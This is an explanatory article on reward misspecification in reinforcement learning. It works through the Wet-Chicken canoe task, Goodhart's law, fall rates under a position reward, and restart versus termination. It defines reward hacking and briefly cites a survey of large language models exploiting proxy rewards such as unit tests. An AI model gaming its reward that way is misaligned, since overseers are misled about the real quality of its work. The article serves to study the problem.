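# Reward misspecification in control tasks: the canoeist near the waterfall and the general problem of proxy rewards

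## Rewards, policies and proxies

Wet-Chicken is a small simulated task in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. A canoeist paddles on a turbulent river that ends in a waterfall, and the goal is to get as near the edge as possible without going over. In *Interpretable Dynamics Models for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Kaiser, Otte and colleagues (2019) set the reward at each moment to the canoeist's distance down the river, from 0 to 5. A fall sends the canoeist back to the start, where the reward is 0, and carries no other penalty. The reward therefore covers only the first part of the goal, getting near the edge. A canoeist who often goes over but quickly gets back downstream can outscore a careful one. Researchers call this reward misspecification, a difference between the reward a learner receives and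 what its designer wants that is big enough to change which behaviours rank higher.

The size of the gap depends on what a fall means. Kaiser and colleagues treat it as lost ground, in which case the reward and the aim agree. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the same river on a grid of 25 squares, states the aim as staying close to the edge without falling off, and adds a large negative reward for a fall. The second reading is more natural if one imagines a real person in the canoe. Nobody built Wet-Chicken as a lesson about bad rewards, though. Hans and Udluft (2009), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation for Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, cite a 1994 Siemens technical report by Tresp, *The wet game of chicken*, and researchers have used the task since then to test learning under uncertainty. It suits that purpose because the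 turbulence varies from place to place and one paddle stroke can have two very different outcomes.

### The vocabulary, on the river

The *state* is the canoe's position along and across the river. An *action* is a paddle stroke, with a direction and a force. Because of the turbulence, the same stroke from the same spot can carry the canoe to different places, and the *transition probabilities* give the chance of each. A task with states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward is a *Markov decision process* if the next state depends only on the present state and action. The canoe task meets this condition because the simulated boat has no momentum, so the route it took to its present position doesn't affect where it goes next.

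A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The canoeist's policy might include "paddle back hard whenever the position passes 4". In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) note that with finitely many states and actions, there is always a best policy that picks the same action every time it is in a given state. The canoeist therefore never needs to choose actions at random, even if the water moves randomly.

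To compare policies, one needs a score for a whole trip. The usual choice is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards weighted down:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward now, $r_1$ is the reward one step later, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Kaiser and colleagues use 0.9, so a reward seven steps away counts for slightly less than half as much as the same reward now. At 0.99, the weight takes about 69 steps to halve. A low discount factor therefore favours a dash for the edge, because the canoeist's recovery from a fall takes place mostly in later steps, which count for less.

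Two invented trips of six steps show how a fall affects the return when $\gamma$ is 0.9. On a cautious trip, the canoeist stays at position 3 throughout, for a return of 14.1. On a bold trip, the canoeist spends two steps at 4, goes over the waterfall, restarts at 0, and spends the last three steps at 3, 4 and 4, for a return of 14.8. The fall adds only a single reward of 0, the same reward the canoeist would get for a step spent waiting at the start.

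Because the turbulence makes every trip different, a learner normally maximises the *expected return*, the mean return over all the trips that a policy could produce. Another common score, used for tasks that go on indefinitely, is the *long-run average reward*, the mean reward per step with no discounting. On this river it is the canoeist's average position. The *fall rate*, the long-run fraction of steps on which the canoeist goes over the waterfall, is a separate number that the learner never receives.

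Both numbers follow from how a policy divides its time. Its *occupancy measure* is the share of time, discounted or long-run, that it spends in each state and action. The policy's score is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by its share. Two policies with the same spread of positions along the river therefore earn the same average reward, even if one falls far more often, for instance because it reaches those positions through rougher water.

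### True rewards and proxy rewards

The *true reward* would express everything the designer wants from the behaviour, while the *proxy reward* is the one the learner receives. Karwowski and colleagues argue that a designer can rarely write down the true reward for a complex task, so it is often more sensible to treat any given reward function as a proxy from the start.

Many differences between the proxy and true rewards are harmless. If the designer of the canoe task doubled every reward, or added 1 to the reward at each step, the scores would change but the policies would stay in the same order. A difference does harm when it changes that order. A learner that exploits such a difference, gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers true reward, is usually said to be *reward hacking*, though formal definitions vary.

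Position serves as the proxy on the river mostly because it is convenient. It is a single number that the simulator already tracks, and a real canoe could get it from a cheap sensor. To write the true reward, somebody would have to decide how many units of position a fall is worth, which no instrument can measure. Position is also easy to learn from. It changes with every stroke, so a learner can tell a slightly better stroke from a slightly worse one within a few trips. A reward that registered only falls would be 0 on most steps and would give the learner no information until after a fall.

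Developers of language and multimodal models also rely on proxies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, attributes this to true human preferences being expensive, noisy and hard to observe. Developers instead use scores from a program trained on human comparisons, the judgements of another AI system, or automatic checks such as unit tests for code. The automatic checks are the most like the canoeist's reward. A test that looks only at the final answer may measure it without error and still ignore how the model reached it. The canoeist's reward likewise measures position on the river with perfect accuracy, and a better sensor would not fix it because the fault lies in what it omits.

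### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the best-known name for the general worry about measures that become targets, comes from central banking. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, worked on a study of how much money people and firms in Britain would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates, and the relationship looked quite stable. The Bank used that finding as one argument for dropping its direct controls on bank lending, since interest rates alone could keep the money supply in check if the relationship held. After a new regime began in 1971, lending and the broad money supply rose sharply, and the estimated relationship broke down within a couple of years, as Goodhart recalled in *Whither Now?* (1997). He attributes much of this to the change of regime itself. Banks that were now free to compete offered such high interest on large deposits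 that some borrowers could take out a loan and deposit it straight back, arguably at a profit.

Other countries had similar trouble between 1972 and 1974. Goodhart noticed that, of the several definitions of money available, the one that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator almost always suffered the worst breakdown. He made a joke of this in a footnote to a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies the paper as *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*, which Goodhart reprinted in 1984. In the version that Karwowski and colleagues quote, a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's own recollection in 1997 is narrower, covering only governments.

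The best-known wording of Goodhart's law came two decades later, from writing about audit. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the inspection of British universities, as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is catchier than Goodhart's original but also stronger, because it covers any measure and has no hedge, while Goodhart wrote about a statistical relationship between two quantities and used the words "tend to". The hedge is worth keeping for reinforcement learning, since Karwowski and colleagues found the effect to be common but not universal in the tasks they simulated.

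In Karwowski and colleagues' account, a proxy reward correlates with the true reward across some range of policies, much as exam marks correlate with knowledge across ordinary students. As a learner optimises the proxy harder, both rewards rise at first. Past some point the correlation breaks down, and further optimisation lowers the true reward while the proxy keeps rising, just as students under enough pressure may start to cheat. Karwowski and colleagues use "Goodharting" only for this rise and fall in the true reward, and treat it as one form of reward hacking among others. A proxy would also be misspecified if optimising it lowered the true reward from the first step, but that would not be Goodharting in their sense.

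In Britain, the monetary relationship broke because banks and borrowers responded to the new regime. This is the mechanism behind the Lucas critique in economics, which says that people change their behaviour when the policy they are subject to changes. The waterfall does not change when a canoeist approaches it, so here the correlation between position and skill can fail purely because of where the search goes. Among paddlers who keep well back, being further downstream may be a fair sign of skill. But a learner that maximises position has no reason to keep back, and close to the edge each extra bit of position brings a higher chance of going over.

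### A wrong reward, a wrong model, a wrong summary

Goodhart's law concerns the reward, but a simulated canoeist may keep going over the waterfall for any of three reasons. Counting how often this happens will not show which reason applies.

If a learner has the exact transition probabilities and unlimited computing time, but its policy still sends the canoe over the waterfall more often than the designer would accept on any view of the risks, the reward may well be at fault because it omits a harm. More data will not fix this, and a better learner will only find the high-scoring policy more reliably.

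Most learners, however, have to estimate the transition probabilities from experience. Kaiser and colleagues study the case where the learner has a fixed record of past transitions and cannot make new trips, which they describe as common in industry, where trying out an untested policy can be dangerous. If the record holds only a few strokes near the edge, and none of them ended in a fall, a model that copies the observed frequencies will put the chance of a fall there at zero. The learner then heads for the edge because it wrongly believes it cannot fall, and would do so even if the reward penalised falls correctly. Hans and Udluft object more generally that most methods optimise only the expected value, which can mislead when there are few observations.

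A model can also be wrong in its form. Kaiser and colleagues tried a standard Gaussian process, a flexible method of fitting curves that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It couldn't represent how turbulence varies across the river or the split between staying in the water and going over, and it described the river too poorly to yield a usable policy. A model with those features built in yielded successful policies from 250 recorded transitions. Neural fitted Q iteration, which learns the value of each action directly without a model, needed about 2,500. These figures measure the data needed to learn the river, and more data would not add a missing penalty to the reward.

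Even when the reward is right and the model is exact, maximising the mean return can cause trouble. Suppose the designer counts a fall as a loss of 100 units, and the reward subtracts that amount. One policy stays back from the waterfall and loses 1 unit on every trip. Another loses nothing on most trips but falls on one in a hundred. The mean loss is 1 unit for both, so a learner that maximises expected return ranks them equally, though the designer may prefer one. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the mean outcome over a chosen worst fraction of cases, distinguishes them. Over the worst 1% of trips, the first policy loses 1 unit and the second loses 100.

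Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*, give the standard terms for two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from having too little data and shrinks as more is collected. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the river's own randomness, such as turbulence, and would remain after any number of trips. An error in the model is epistemic. The choice between a mean and a worst-case measure matters even when only aleatoric uncertainty is left.

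In practice the three get mixed up. When a program infers the reward from human ratings, thin data can make the reward wrong, just as it can make a model of the river wrong. Wang and colleagues describe strong optimisation pushing language models towards outputs that the evaluator's training data hardly covered. Errors can also cancel, as when a model that exaggerates the danger near the edge keeps the canoeist back even though the reward ignores falls. Better data may then at first lead to more falls. A designer worried about rare disasters can also keep the mean as the objective and increase the penalty for a fall until the learner behaves cautiously. That may work well enough, but the penalty no longer estimates how bad a fall is.

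## The canoeist task and its rules

The title of Volker Tresp's 1994 report refers to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. Later papers mostly take the rules from Hans and Udluft, who restated Tresp's version in 2009 and then extended it.

Tresp models the river as a line, with the canoe starting at $x = 0$ and the waterfall at $x = l$. The current carries the canoe 1 unit downstream per step, and the canoeist decides only when and how hard to brake. The canoeist can drift to $x + 1$, hold at $x$, or paddle back to $x - 1$. Turbulence then shifts the canoe by a random amount, distributed uniformly between 2.5 units upstream and 2.5 units downstream. The reward is $x$, and going over the waterfall returns the canoe to 0.

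The two-dimensional river adds a choice of water. It has a width $w$, and two more actions move the canoe one unit to the left or right. With $y$ as the position across the river, the flow $v$ and the turbulence $b$ are

$$v = \frac{3y}{w}, \qquad b = 3.5 - v.$$

At $y = 0$ the water doesn't flow but is very rough, and it gets faster and calmer towards the other bank. The flow of 1 and turbulence of 2.5 in Tresp's original river now occur only a third of the way across.

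### One step at a time

Hans and Udluft ran their main experiments on grids of 100 and 400 squares. A smaller grid, with five positions in each direction, is easier to follow, and Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, set out its rules in full. Each action has a part along the river, $a_x$, and a part across it, $a_y$:

- drift: (0, 0)
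- hold: (−1, 0)
- paddle back: (−2, 0)
- right: (0, 1)
- left: (0, −1)

The simulator draws a new random number $\tau$ between −1 and 1 at every step and computes

$$\hat{x} = \text{round}(x + a_x + v + \tau b), \qquad \hat{y} = y + a_y.$$

If $\hat{x}$ is more than 4, the canoe has gone over, and it restarts at (0, 0). If $\hat{x}$ is below 0, the canoe stops at 0. A canoe that steers into a bank stays at the bank. The trip has no end, so after a fall the canoeist simply carries on from the start. (The formula as printed by Scholl and colleagues has the sideways move begin from $x$ instead of $y$, a slip that *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* repeats.)

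Suppose the canoe is at $x = 3$, $y = 2$, and the canoeist holds. The flow there is 1.2 and the turbulence 2.3. Without turbulence the canoe would reach $3 - 1 + 1.2 = 3.2$. If $\tau$ is 0.5, turbulence adds 1.15, the total of 4.35 rounds to 4, and the canoeist earns the highest reward on the grid. If $\tau$ is 0.6, the total of 4.58 rounds to 5, and the canoe goes over. Over all values of $\tau$, the canoe has about a 22% chance of landing on each of 2, 3 and 4, the same chance of going over, and a 13% chance of landing on 1. The average next position is 2.1, even though the canoeist was trying to stay at 3.

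On the grid, the canoeist can't move sideways and paddle against the current in the same step, so crossing each lane means taking the full force of the current once.

The continuous versions remove this restriction. Kaiser and colleagues let the canoe be anywhere between 0 and 5 and let the canoeist paddle along and across the river at once, with a push along the river from −2 to +1. *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2016) allows only −2 to 0, so its canoeist can never paddle towards the waterfall. It also swaps the letters $x$ and $y$ and, like *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), writes the reward as minus the remaining distance. This reward runs from −5 at the start to 0 at the edge.

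The negative reward is the position minus 5, so an average reward of −2.34, which Depeweg and colleagues treat as close to the best attainable on their river, means an average position of 2.66. Subtracting 5 from every reward does not change the ranking of policies, because the trip continues after a fall. If a fall ended the trip, every further step would lower the score, and a canoeist could improve it by going over the waterfall as soon as possible. The 2026 grid in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* is the only variant that changes the incentives, because it penalizes the fall itself.

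### The slow bank and the fast bank

The table gives the possible movement in one step on the 25-square river, before rounding, with downstream as positive. The last column gives the chance of going over the waterfall from $x = 4$, the last square before it, when the canoeist paddles upstream as hard as possible.

| Lane ($y$) | Flow | Turbulence | Movement when drifting | Movement when paddling back | Chance of a fall from $x = 4$, paddling back |
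|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.5 | −3.5 to 3.5 | −5.5 to 1.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.9 | −2.3 to 3.5 | −4.3 to 1.5 | 17% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.3 | −1.1 to 3.5 | −3.1 to 1.5 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 to 3.5 | −1.9 to 1.5 | 29% |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 to 3.5 | −0.7 to 1.5 | 45% |

For the same position and the same stroke, the chance of a fall is lowest at the slow bank, where the water is roughest. The furthest the water can carry the canoe downstream is the same in every lane, and rough water is as likely to push it upstream as down. Papers on the task usually describe the slow bank as the place where the canoeist falls unpredictably, and the fast bank as the place where the current is too strong to fight. Both descriptions are fair, but they can give the impression that rough water is more dangerous than a fast current.

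The canoeist loses position on the slow bank. If a canoeist at $x = 3$ paddles back, the stroke cannot end in a fall in any lane, except when $\tau$ is exactly 1, which has probability zero. The average next position is 1.4 on the slow bank, because the turbulence often throws the canoe most of the way back to the start. It is 2.8 in lane 3 and 3.4 on the fast bank. But on the fast bank the stroke leaves the canoe at $x = 4$ almost half the time, and from there even the hardest backstroke fails to prevent a fall 45% of the time. The canoeist can therefore stay near the edge in fast water for only a step or two.

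A canoeist who wants to stay in roughly the same position has two obvious options. Holding in lane 2 gives an average drift of 0.2 downstream, while paddling back in lane 3 gives an average drift of 0.2 upstream with less turbulence. Beyond lane 3, the current is too strong for paddling back to keep the canoe in place. In the continuous version, the fast bank is at $y = 5$, where the flow is 3 and the turbulence is only 0.5. Even full back-paddling there leaves the canoe at least half a unit further downstream at every step, so a canoeist who stays at that bank is certain to go over the waterfall within about ten steps of the start.

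### What the task was built to test

Depeweg and colleagues call the river's noise *heteroskedastic*, meaning the amount of noise varies from place to place, and the outcomes near the waterfall *bimodal*, meaning they fall into two separate groups. These two features make the river hard to learn.

On the continuous river, turbulence spreads the canoe's next position over 7 units at the slow bank and 1 unit at the fast bank. A model that assumes the same noise level everywhere will be badly wrong about the noise at at least one bank.

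The split between staying on the river and going over the waterfall is harder to model. If the canoe is at $x = 2.5$ on the fast bank and the canoeist makes the neutral stroke, which in Kaiser and colleagues' version is a slight upstream push of 0.5, the canoe lands between 4.5 and 5 half the time. The other half, it goes over and reappears at 0. The average outcome is about 2.4, where the canoe can't be after that stroke. A model that predicts a single bell curve around the average would put its highest probability there.

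The two difficulties also interact. With the same neutral stroke, the danger begins at $x = 2$ in every lane. On the slow bank, the chance of a fall rises gradually to 43% at the edge, while on the fast bank it goes from 0 to 100% between $x = 2$ and $x = 3$. A learner therefore has to learn a gradual rise in risk on one side of the river and a near-step on the other. In *Bayesian Decomposition of Multi-Modal Dynamical Systems for Reinforcement Learning*, Kaiser, Otte and colleagues recovered this pattern from recorded transitions using a model with a separate component for the probability of a fall.

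Siemens researchers had a practical reason to study this kind of problem. Scholl and colleagues give gas turbine control as an example where a program must often learn from existing records, and Depeweg and colleagues tested their method on turbine data as well as on the river. They called it the first model-based solution to a 20-year-old problem. That claim is most accurate for the continuous version of the river, because Hans and Udluft had already estimated transition probabilities on a grid and used them to plan.

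Position is a sensible reward for comparing two ways of modelling turbulence. It draws the learner towards the stretch of river where prediction is hardest, and a learner with a poor model quickly gets a low score. The comparison could be made without deciding how bad a fall was.

### Why no policy avoids falls for ever

The stated aim is to get close to the edge "without falling down", as Hans and Udluft put it. Taken literally, over an unlimited trip, no canoeist can achieve that. The reason lies in the way the flow and the turbulence add up:

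$$v + b = v + (3.5 - v) = 3.5.$$

The flow cancels, so the strongest possible push downstream is 3.5 units in every lane. The strongest backstroke offsets 2 units of that, so the water can still carry the canoe up to 1.5 units closer to the waterfall in a single step.

One such step is harmless if the canoe is far enough back, but a run of them is not. On the 25-square grid, a canoe whose canoeist paddles back moves at least one square downstream whenever the net movement is 0.5 or more. For this the flow and turbulence together must come to at least 2.5, out of a range that ends at 3.5 and is $2b$ wide. The probability is therefore

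$$\frac{3.5 - 2.5}{2b} = \frac{1}{2b} \geq \frac{1}{7},$$

because $b$ is never more than 3.5. Any other action resists the current less, so it gives a probability at least as high. Five such moves in a row take the canoe from the start over the edge, and from anywhere else it goes over sooner. Since the turbulence at each step is independent of what came before, every block of five steps contains a fall with a probability of at least

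$$\left(\frac{1}{7}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{16{,}807}.$$

The probability of getting through $n$ blocks without a fall is then at most $(1 - 1/16{,}807)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. With probability 1, the canoeist eventually goes over the waterfall, restarts, and goes over again. The argument doesn't depend on how the canoeist chooses actions, so it applies to random policies and to policies with a perfect memory of the trip.

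It also works on the continuous river, with smaller numbers. Even against full back-paddling, the canoe has at least a 1/14 chance of moving more than one unit downstream, and five such moves again take it past the edge.

These are lower limits, and they allow falls to be very rare. A canoeist who only paddles back along the slow bank of the 25-square river goes over the waterfall about once in 10,000 steps, but has an average position of only 0.2. So "never fall" can't be a requirement here, at least over an unlimited trip. A designer who cares about falls has to set either an acceptable rate or a penalty for each fall.

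### Three exact scores

The task has only 25 states, one for each square of the river, and five actions, so a computer can list every transition probability and find the exact best policy for a given reward without any trial runs. Scholl and colleagues did this for the position reward, with a discount factor of 0.95, and reported the exact expected returns of three policies.

At that discount factor the weights on all future rewards add up to $1/(1 - 0.95) = 20$. Multiplying a return by 0.05 therefore turns it into a weighted average position, on a scale from 0 to 4.

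| Policy | Expected return | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| Every action equally likely | 20.7 | 1.0 |
| Hand-written baseline | 29.8 | 1.5 |
| Optimal for the position reward | 43.1 | 2.2 |

The weights are larger for early steps, when the canoe is still on its way down from the start, so the long-run averages are probably a little higher.

Scholl and colleagues wrote the baseline by reasoning about the river, without using the transition probabilities. They guessed that the middle square, (2, 2), might be the best place because it is a compromise between low reward and high risk, and between rough water and fast water. Their canoeist heads for that square, paddles back on reaching it, and takes a random action one step in ten to add variety to the records. The guess is cautious, and the policy averages only position 1.5 although it aims for 2. This is probably partly because paddling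 back at (2, 2) moves the canoe about 0.7 upstream on average, after accounting for rounding and the stop at 0.

The optimal policy collects 45% more than the baseline, but its average position is barely past the middle of the grid. No policy can do better on this reward, so no learner could average 3 or more on the 25-square river.

None of the three figures includes a count of falls, which matters because researchers often use the word "safe" in connection with this river. Scholl and colleagues work on *safe policy improvement*, which aims to ensure that a policy learned from records is, with high probability, at least about as good as the policy that produced them. *More for Less* (2023) treats the 25-square river as a standard benchmark for the same problem. "Good" here refers to expected return, so a new policy that scored 31 would count as a safe improvement even if it went over the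 waterfall twice as often as the baseline.

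## What maximising position makes the canoeist do

A return of 43.1 does not show how often the canoeist went over the waterfall, but the rules of the 25-square river in Scholl and colleagues are enough to calculate it. The figures below come from that calculation, not from any of the papers.

The slow bank, $y = 0$, is the simplest case because a canoeist who never steers sideways stays within five squares. There is no current there, and after rounding, turbulence moves the canoe by a whole number from −3 to 3, each with probability 1/7.

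### Equal scores, nine times the falls

The *aim point*, $m$, is the canoe's position plus the effect of the stroke, which is where the canoe would end up without turbulence. From position 3, drifting gives an aim point of 3, holding gives 2, and paddling back gives 1. Turbulence then moves the canoe to one of the seven squares from $m - 3$ to $m + 3$, each equally likely. A position below 0 becomes 0 because the canoe stops at the top of the river, and a position above 4 becomes 0 because the canoe has gone over the waterfall and restarts.

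| Aim point | Chance of a fall | Chance of reaching 0 without a fall | Total chance of ending at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| 2 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 |
| 3 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 3/7 |
| 4 | 3/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

In all four rows, the canoe has a 1/7 chance of landing on each of positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. Moving the aim point downstream only makes a harmless return to the start less likely and a fall more likely by the same amount.

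Now take a canoeist who always drifts, so that the aim point is the current position. From 0, the canoe stays at 0 with probability 4/7, and from anywhere else it returns to 0 with probability 3/7. If $p_0$ is the long-run share of time at 0, then

$$p_0 = \tfrac{4}{7}p_0 + \tfrac{3}{7}(1 - p_0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The canoe spends 1/7 of its time at each of 1, 2 and 3, because it lands there with probability 1/7 from every square. It can't reach 4 from 0, so its share of time at 4 is half of 1/7, or 1/14. The average position is

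$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3}{7} + \frac{4}{14} = \frac{8}{7}.$$

For the fall rate, multiply the time spent at 2, 3 and 4 by the chance of a fall from each:

$$\frac{1}{7}\cdot\frac{1}{7} + \frac{1}{7}\cdot\frac{2}{7} + \frac{1}{14}\cdot\frac{3}{7} = \frac{9}{98}.$$

A more careful canoeist aims for 1 whenever possible, and otherwise for the reachable point nearest to 1. This canoeist drifts at 0 and 1, holds at 2, and paddles back at 3 and 4. The shares of time and the average of 8/7 are the same as before, but this canoeist can fall only from position 4, where even the hardest backstroke leaves the aim point at 2. The fall rate is $\frac{1}{14} \cdot \frac{1}{7} = \frac{1}{98}$, a ninth of the drifter's.

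Two other policies are even more cautious. A canoeist who aims for position 0 reaches position 4 only from 3 or 4, and spends 1/42 of the time there. One who always paddles back spends 203, 35, 6 and 1 of every 1,421 steps at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, and the rest at 0.

| Policy on the slow bank | Average position | Fall rate | Steps per fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drift | 8/7 (1.14) | 9/98 | 11 |
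| Aim for 1 | 8/7 (1.14) | 1/98 | 98 |
| Aim for 0 | 20/21 (0.95) | 1/294 | 294 |
| Always paddle back | 295/1,421 (0.21) | 1/9,947 | 9,947 |

The drifter and the canoeist who aims for 1 earn the same reward at any discount factor, because both move between positions with the same probabilities. An observer who saw only their positions over time could not tell them apart. Any policy that drifts at 0 and 1, drifts or holds at 2, and does anything at 3 and 4 also earns this reward. There are 18 such policies with a fixed action on each square, and no policy that stays on this bank earns more. Rewarding position does not favour any of the 18 over the others, so the number of falls will depend on incidental details such as how the program breaks ties.

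### What a fall would have to cost

If the designer subtracts $c$ units for each fall, a policy's long-run score is its average position minus $c$ times its fall rate. Any penalty above zero makes aiming for 1 score higher than drifting, because the two have the same average position.

Further caution reduces the position the canoeist collects. Over 294 steps, a canoeist who aims for 1 falls three times on average and one who aims for 0 falls once. The second canoeist gives up 56 units of position to avoid two falls, so aiming for 0 is better only if avoiding a fall is worth more than 28 units, about as much as a canoeist on this bank collects in 25 ordinary steps.

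Aiming for 0 and always paddling back do equally well when the penalty for a fall is about 226, but another policy beats both at that penalty. A canoeist can aim for −1, a point upstream of the start, by holding at 0 and paddling back everywhere else. The average position is then 127/245, or about 0.52, with one fall in 1,715 steps. On the slow bank, aiming for −1 is the best policy for penalties between 154 and 644, and always paddling back becomes worthwhile only above 644.

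The best policy therefore changes only when the penalty for a fall crosses 28, 154 or 644. A designer can choose well without knowing the exact penalty, since 40 and 100, for example, lead to the same policy.

### Away from the slow bank

The exact tie depends on very rough water and a short river. On the slow bank, turbulence can throw the canoe three squares either way, so a canoeist who aims anywhere from position 1 to 4 can land on any of those four positions. In the calmer lanes, the canoe lands closer to where the canoeist aims, and aiming too far downstream loses position as well as causing falls.

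A fall also sets the canoeist back further in the other lanes than on the slow bank. Turbulence can push a canoe in lane 2 back to the top of lane 2, but a fall sends it to the corner at (0, 0), two lanes away. The canoeist then has to cross the river again, one lane per step. A canoeist on the slow bank has no crossing to repeat, so a fall and a push back to the start have the same value there.

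A canoeist who maximises position on the whole river soon leaves the slow bank. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best policy is to start steering right immediately and continue until lane 3, except at positions 3 and 4 in lane 2, where the canoeist paddles back first. In lane 3, the canoeist drifts at positions 0 and 1, holds at 2, and paddles back at 3 and 4. This policy has an expected return of 43.1, which matches the optimum that Scholl and colleagues report.

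This canoeist leaves the starting square immediately and returns to it only by falling, so the trip divides into cycles that each end in a fall. On average, a cycle lasts 12.7 steps and its positions add up to 29.2. The long-run average position is therefore 2.29, and the canoeist falls on 7.8% of steps.

Suppose the canoeist stops in lane 2 instead and steers there by the same rule. The average position drops by about 15%, to 1.95, and the fall rate roughly halves, to 4.0% per step. The canoeist in lane 2 has the better score if the penalty for a fall, on top of the lost ground, is more than about 9 units. That threshold is much lower than the 28 units on the slow bank, and it does not depend on a tie.

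Nine units is only what the canoeist earns in about four average steps. Even under the position reward alone, a fall lowers the expected return, because a canoeist at position 3 in lane 3 can expect a discounted return about 6.5 units higher than one back at the start. Kaiser and colleagues describe this as an implicit incentive to avoid drops, and add that a successful policy still accepts some of them. On their continuous river, policies trained on position had a drop rate of 21.8%. This rate is not directly comparable with 7.8%, because the canoeist there has different strokes available, but falling is a routine part of a high score on both rivers.

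### Restarting against ending the run

All these figures assume that the canoeist carries on after a fall. Many reinforcement learning tasks instead end the run at a failure, so the learner gets no more reward. Carrying on and ending the run are easy to confuse because a simulator usually resets in both cases. *CaT* (2024), which trains legged robots, distinguishes them explicitly. Its terminations cut off future rewards in the learner's calculations, but the robot need not return to a starting position.

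Ending the run after a fall would penalise falling without anyone having to choose a penalty. At a discount factor of 0.95, a canoeist who stands at the start of the slow bank and either drifts or aims for 1 has an expected return of 21.4. A canoeist who restarts after a fall can still expect that return, but one whose run ends loses it, so ending the run makes a fall about 21 units worse.

When a fall ends the run, aiming for 1 and drifting are no longer tied. The expected return from the start is 18.2 for the canoeist who aims for 1 and 8.2 for the one who drifts. Aiming for 0 is still not worthwhile.

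The return forfeited by a fall depends on choices that have little to do with how bad the fall is. It is about 10 units with a discount factor of 0.9 and about 113 with 0.99. At 0.99, the best policy on the slow bank does switch to aiming for 0. The forfeited return also rises with skill, because a better canoeist has more future reward to lose. For the best policy on the whole river at 0.95, it is about 41 units, almost twice the figure for the slow bank.

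With the reward that Depeweg and colleagues use, position minus 5, the start of the slow bank is worth about −79 at a discount factor of 0.95, so ending the run there would spare the canoeist a loss. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that isolates this effect. In both tasks, the agent can move back and forth between two states or step into a third that ends the run. Every reward is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second, so a learner with a built-in bias towards stopping early does badly on the first and well on the second.

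In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) compared restarting with ending on simulated robots rewarded for moving forward quickly. They trained each learning algorithm twice. In the first version, a robot about to fall was returned to its starting pose with a penalty of 10, and later rewards still counted. In the second, the learner counted rewards only up to the reset. They then ran all the trained policies for 10,000 steps with restarts. With soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, the humanoid robot trained with later rewards counted was reset 163.5 times on average and earned 8.0 per step. The one trained to count rewards only up to the reset was reset 1.4 times and earned 6.2.

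The robots trained with restarts fell more often in 11 of the 12 comparisons on the three designs that reset when they were about to fall. Wan and colleagues think this is because a robot loses little by resetting compared with what it gains from aggressive movement. They argue that letting a robot learn when to fall can give better overall performance than trying to avoid every fall, so they don't treat the extra falls as a defect.

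Some of those falls, however, earned the robots nothing. When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 to 100, the humanoid trained with the same algorithm went from 215 resets to about 2, while its reward before subtracting the penalty hardly changed, from 7.64 to 7.61 per step. This resembles the slow bank, where a canoeist can avoid eight falls in nine without losing any reward. But the resemblance is loose, because these learners don't find the exact optimum, and a higher penalty may have helped some of them to train. With the same algorithm, one of the other robots fell more often under the higher penalty, although the results varied widely between runs.

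*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) gives a different reason for ending the run. Its method stops whenever a policy breaks a constraint, because an ideal policy would never break one and so the learner doesn't need to know how to proceed afterwards. This makes sense for constraints a policy can satisfy. On an unlimited trip down this river, however, every policy eventually goes over the waterfall, so no such ideal policy exists and what happens after a fall is always part of the task.

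So nobody can tell what behaviour a reward encourages from its formula alone. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) treat the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions for ending a run as parts of the problem's specification. Only one of the ten papers on self-driving cars that they examined closely stated all four.

### Is the reward wrong?

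There is a good case that nothing is wrong with the position reward. Wet-Chicken is a game, and its score is the canoeist's position. A fall loses all the ground gained, and the canoeist weighs that loss correctly. If going over the waterfall on 7.8% of steps gives the highest score, then doing so is good play, just as a good poker player loses many hands. Falls do no other harm in the simulation, since nobody gets hurt and the canoe doesn't wear out.

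Research practice mostly supports this view. Hans and Udluft ran each learned policy for 100 trips of 1,000 steps and reported its average reward but not its number of falls. *More for Less* ran each experiment 1,000 times and also reports the mean over the worst 10% and 1% of those repetitions. But these are the repetitions in which the learned policy had the lowest expected return, not the trips with the most falls. If falls mattered in themselves, someone running these tests would probably have counted them.

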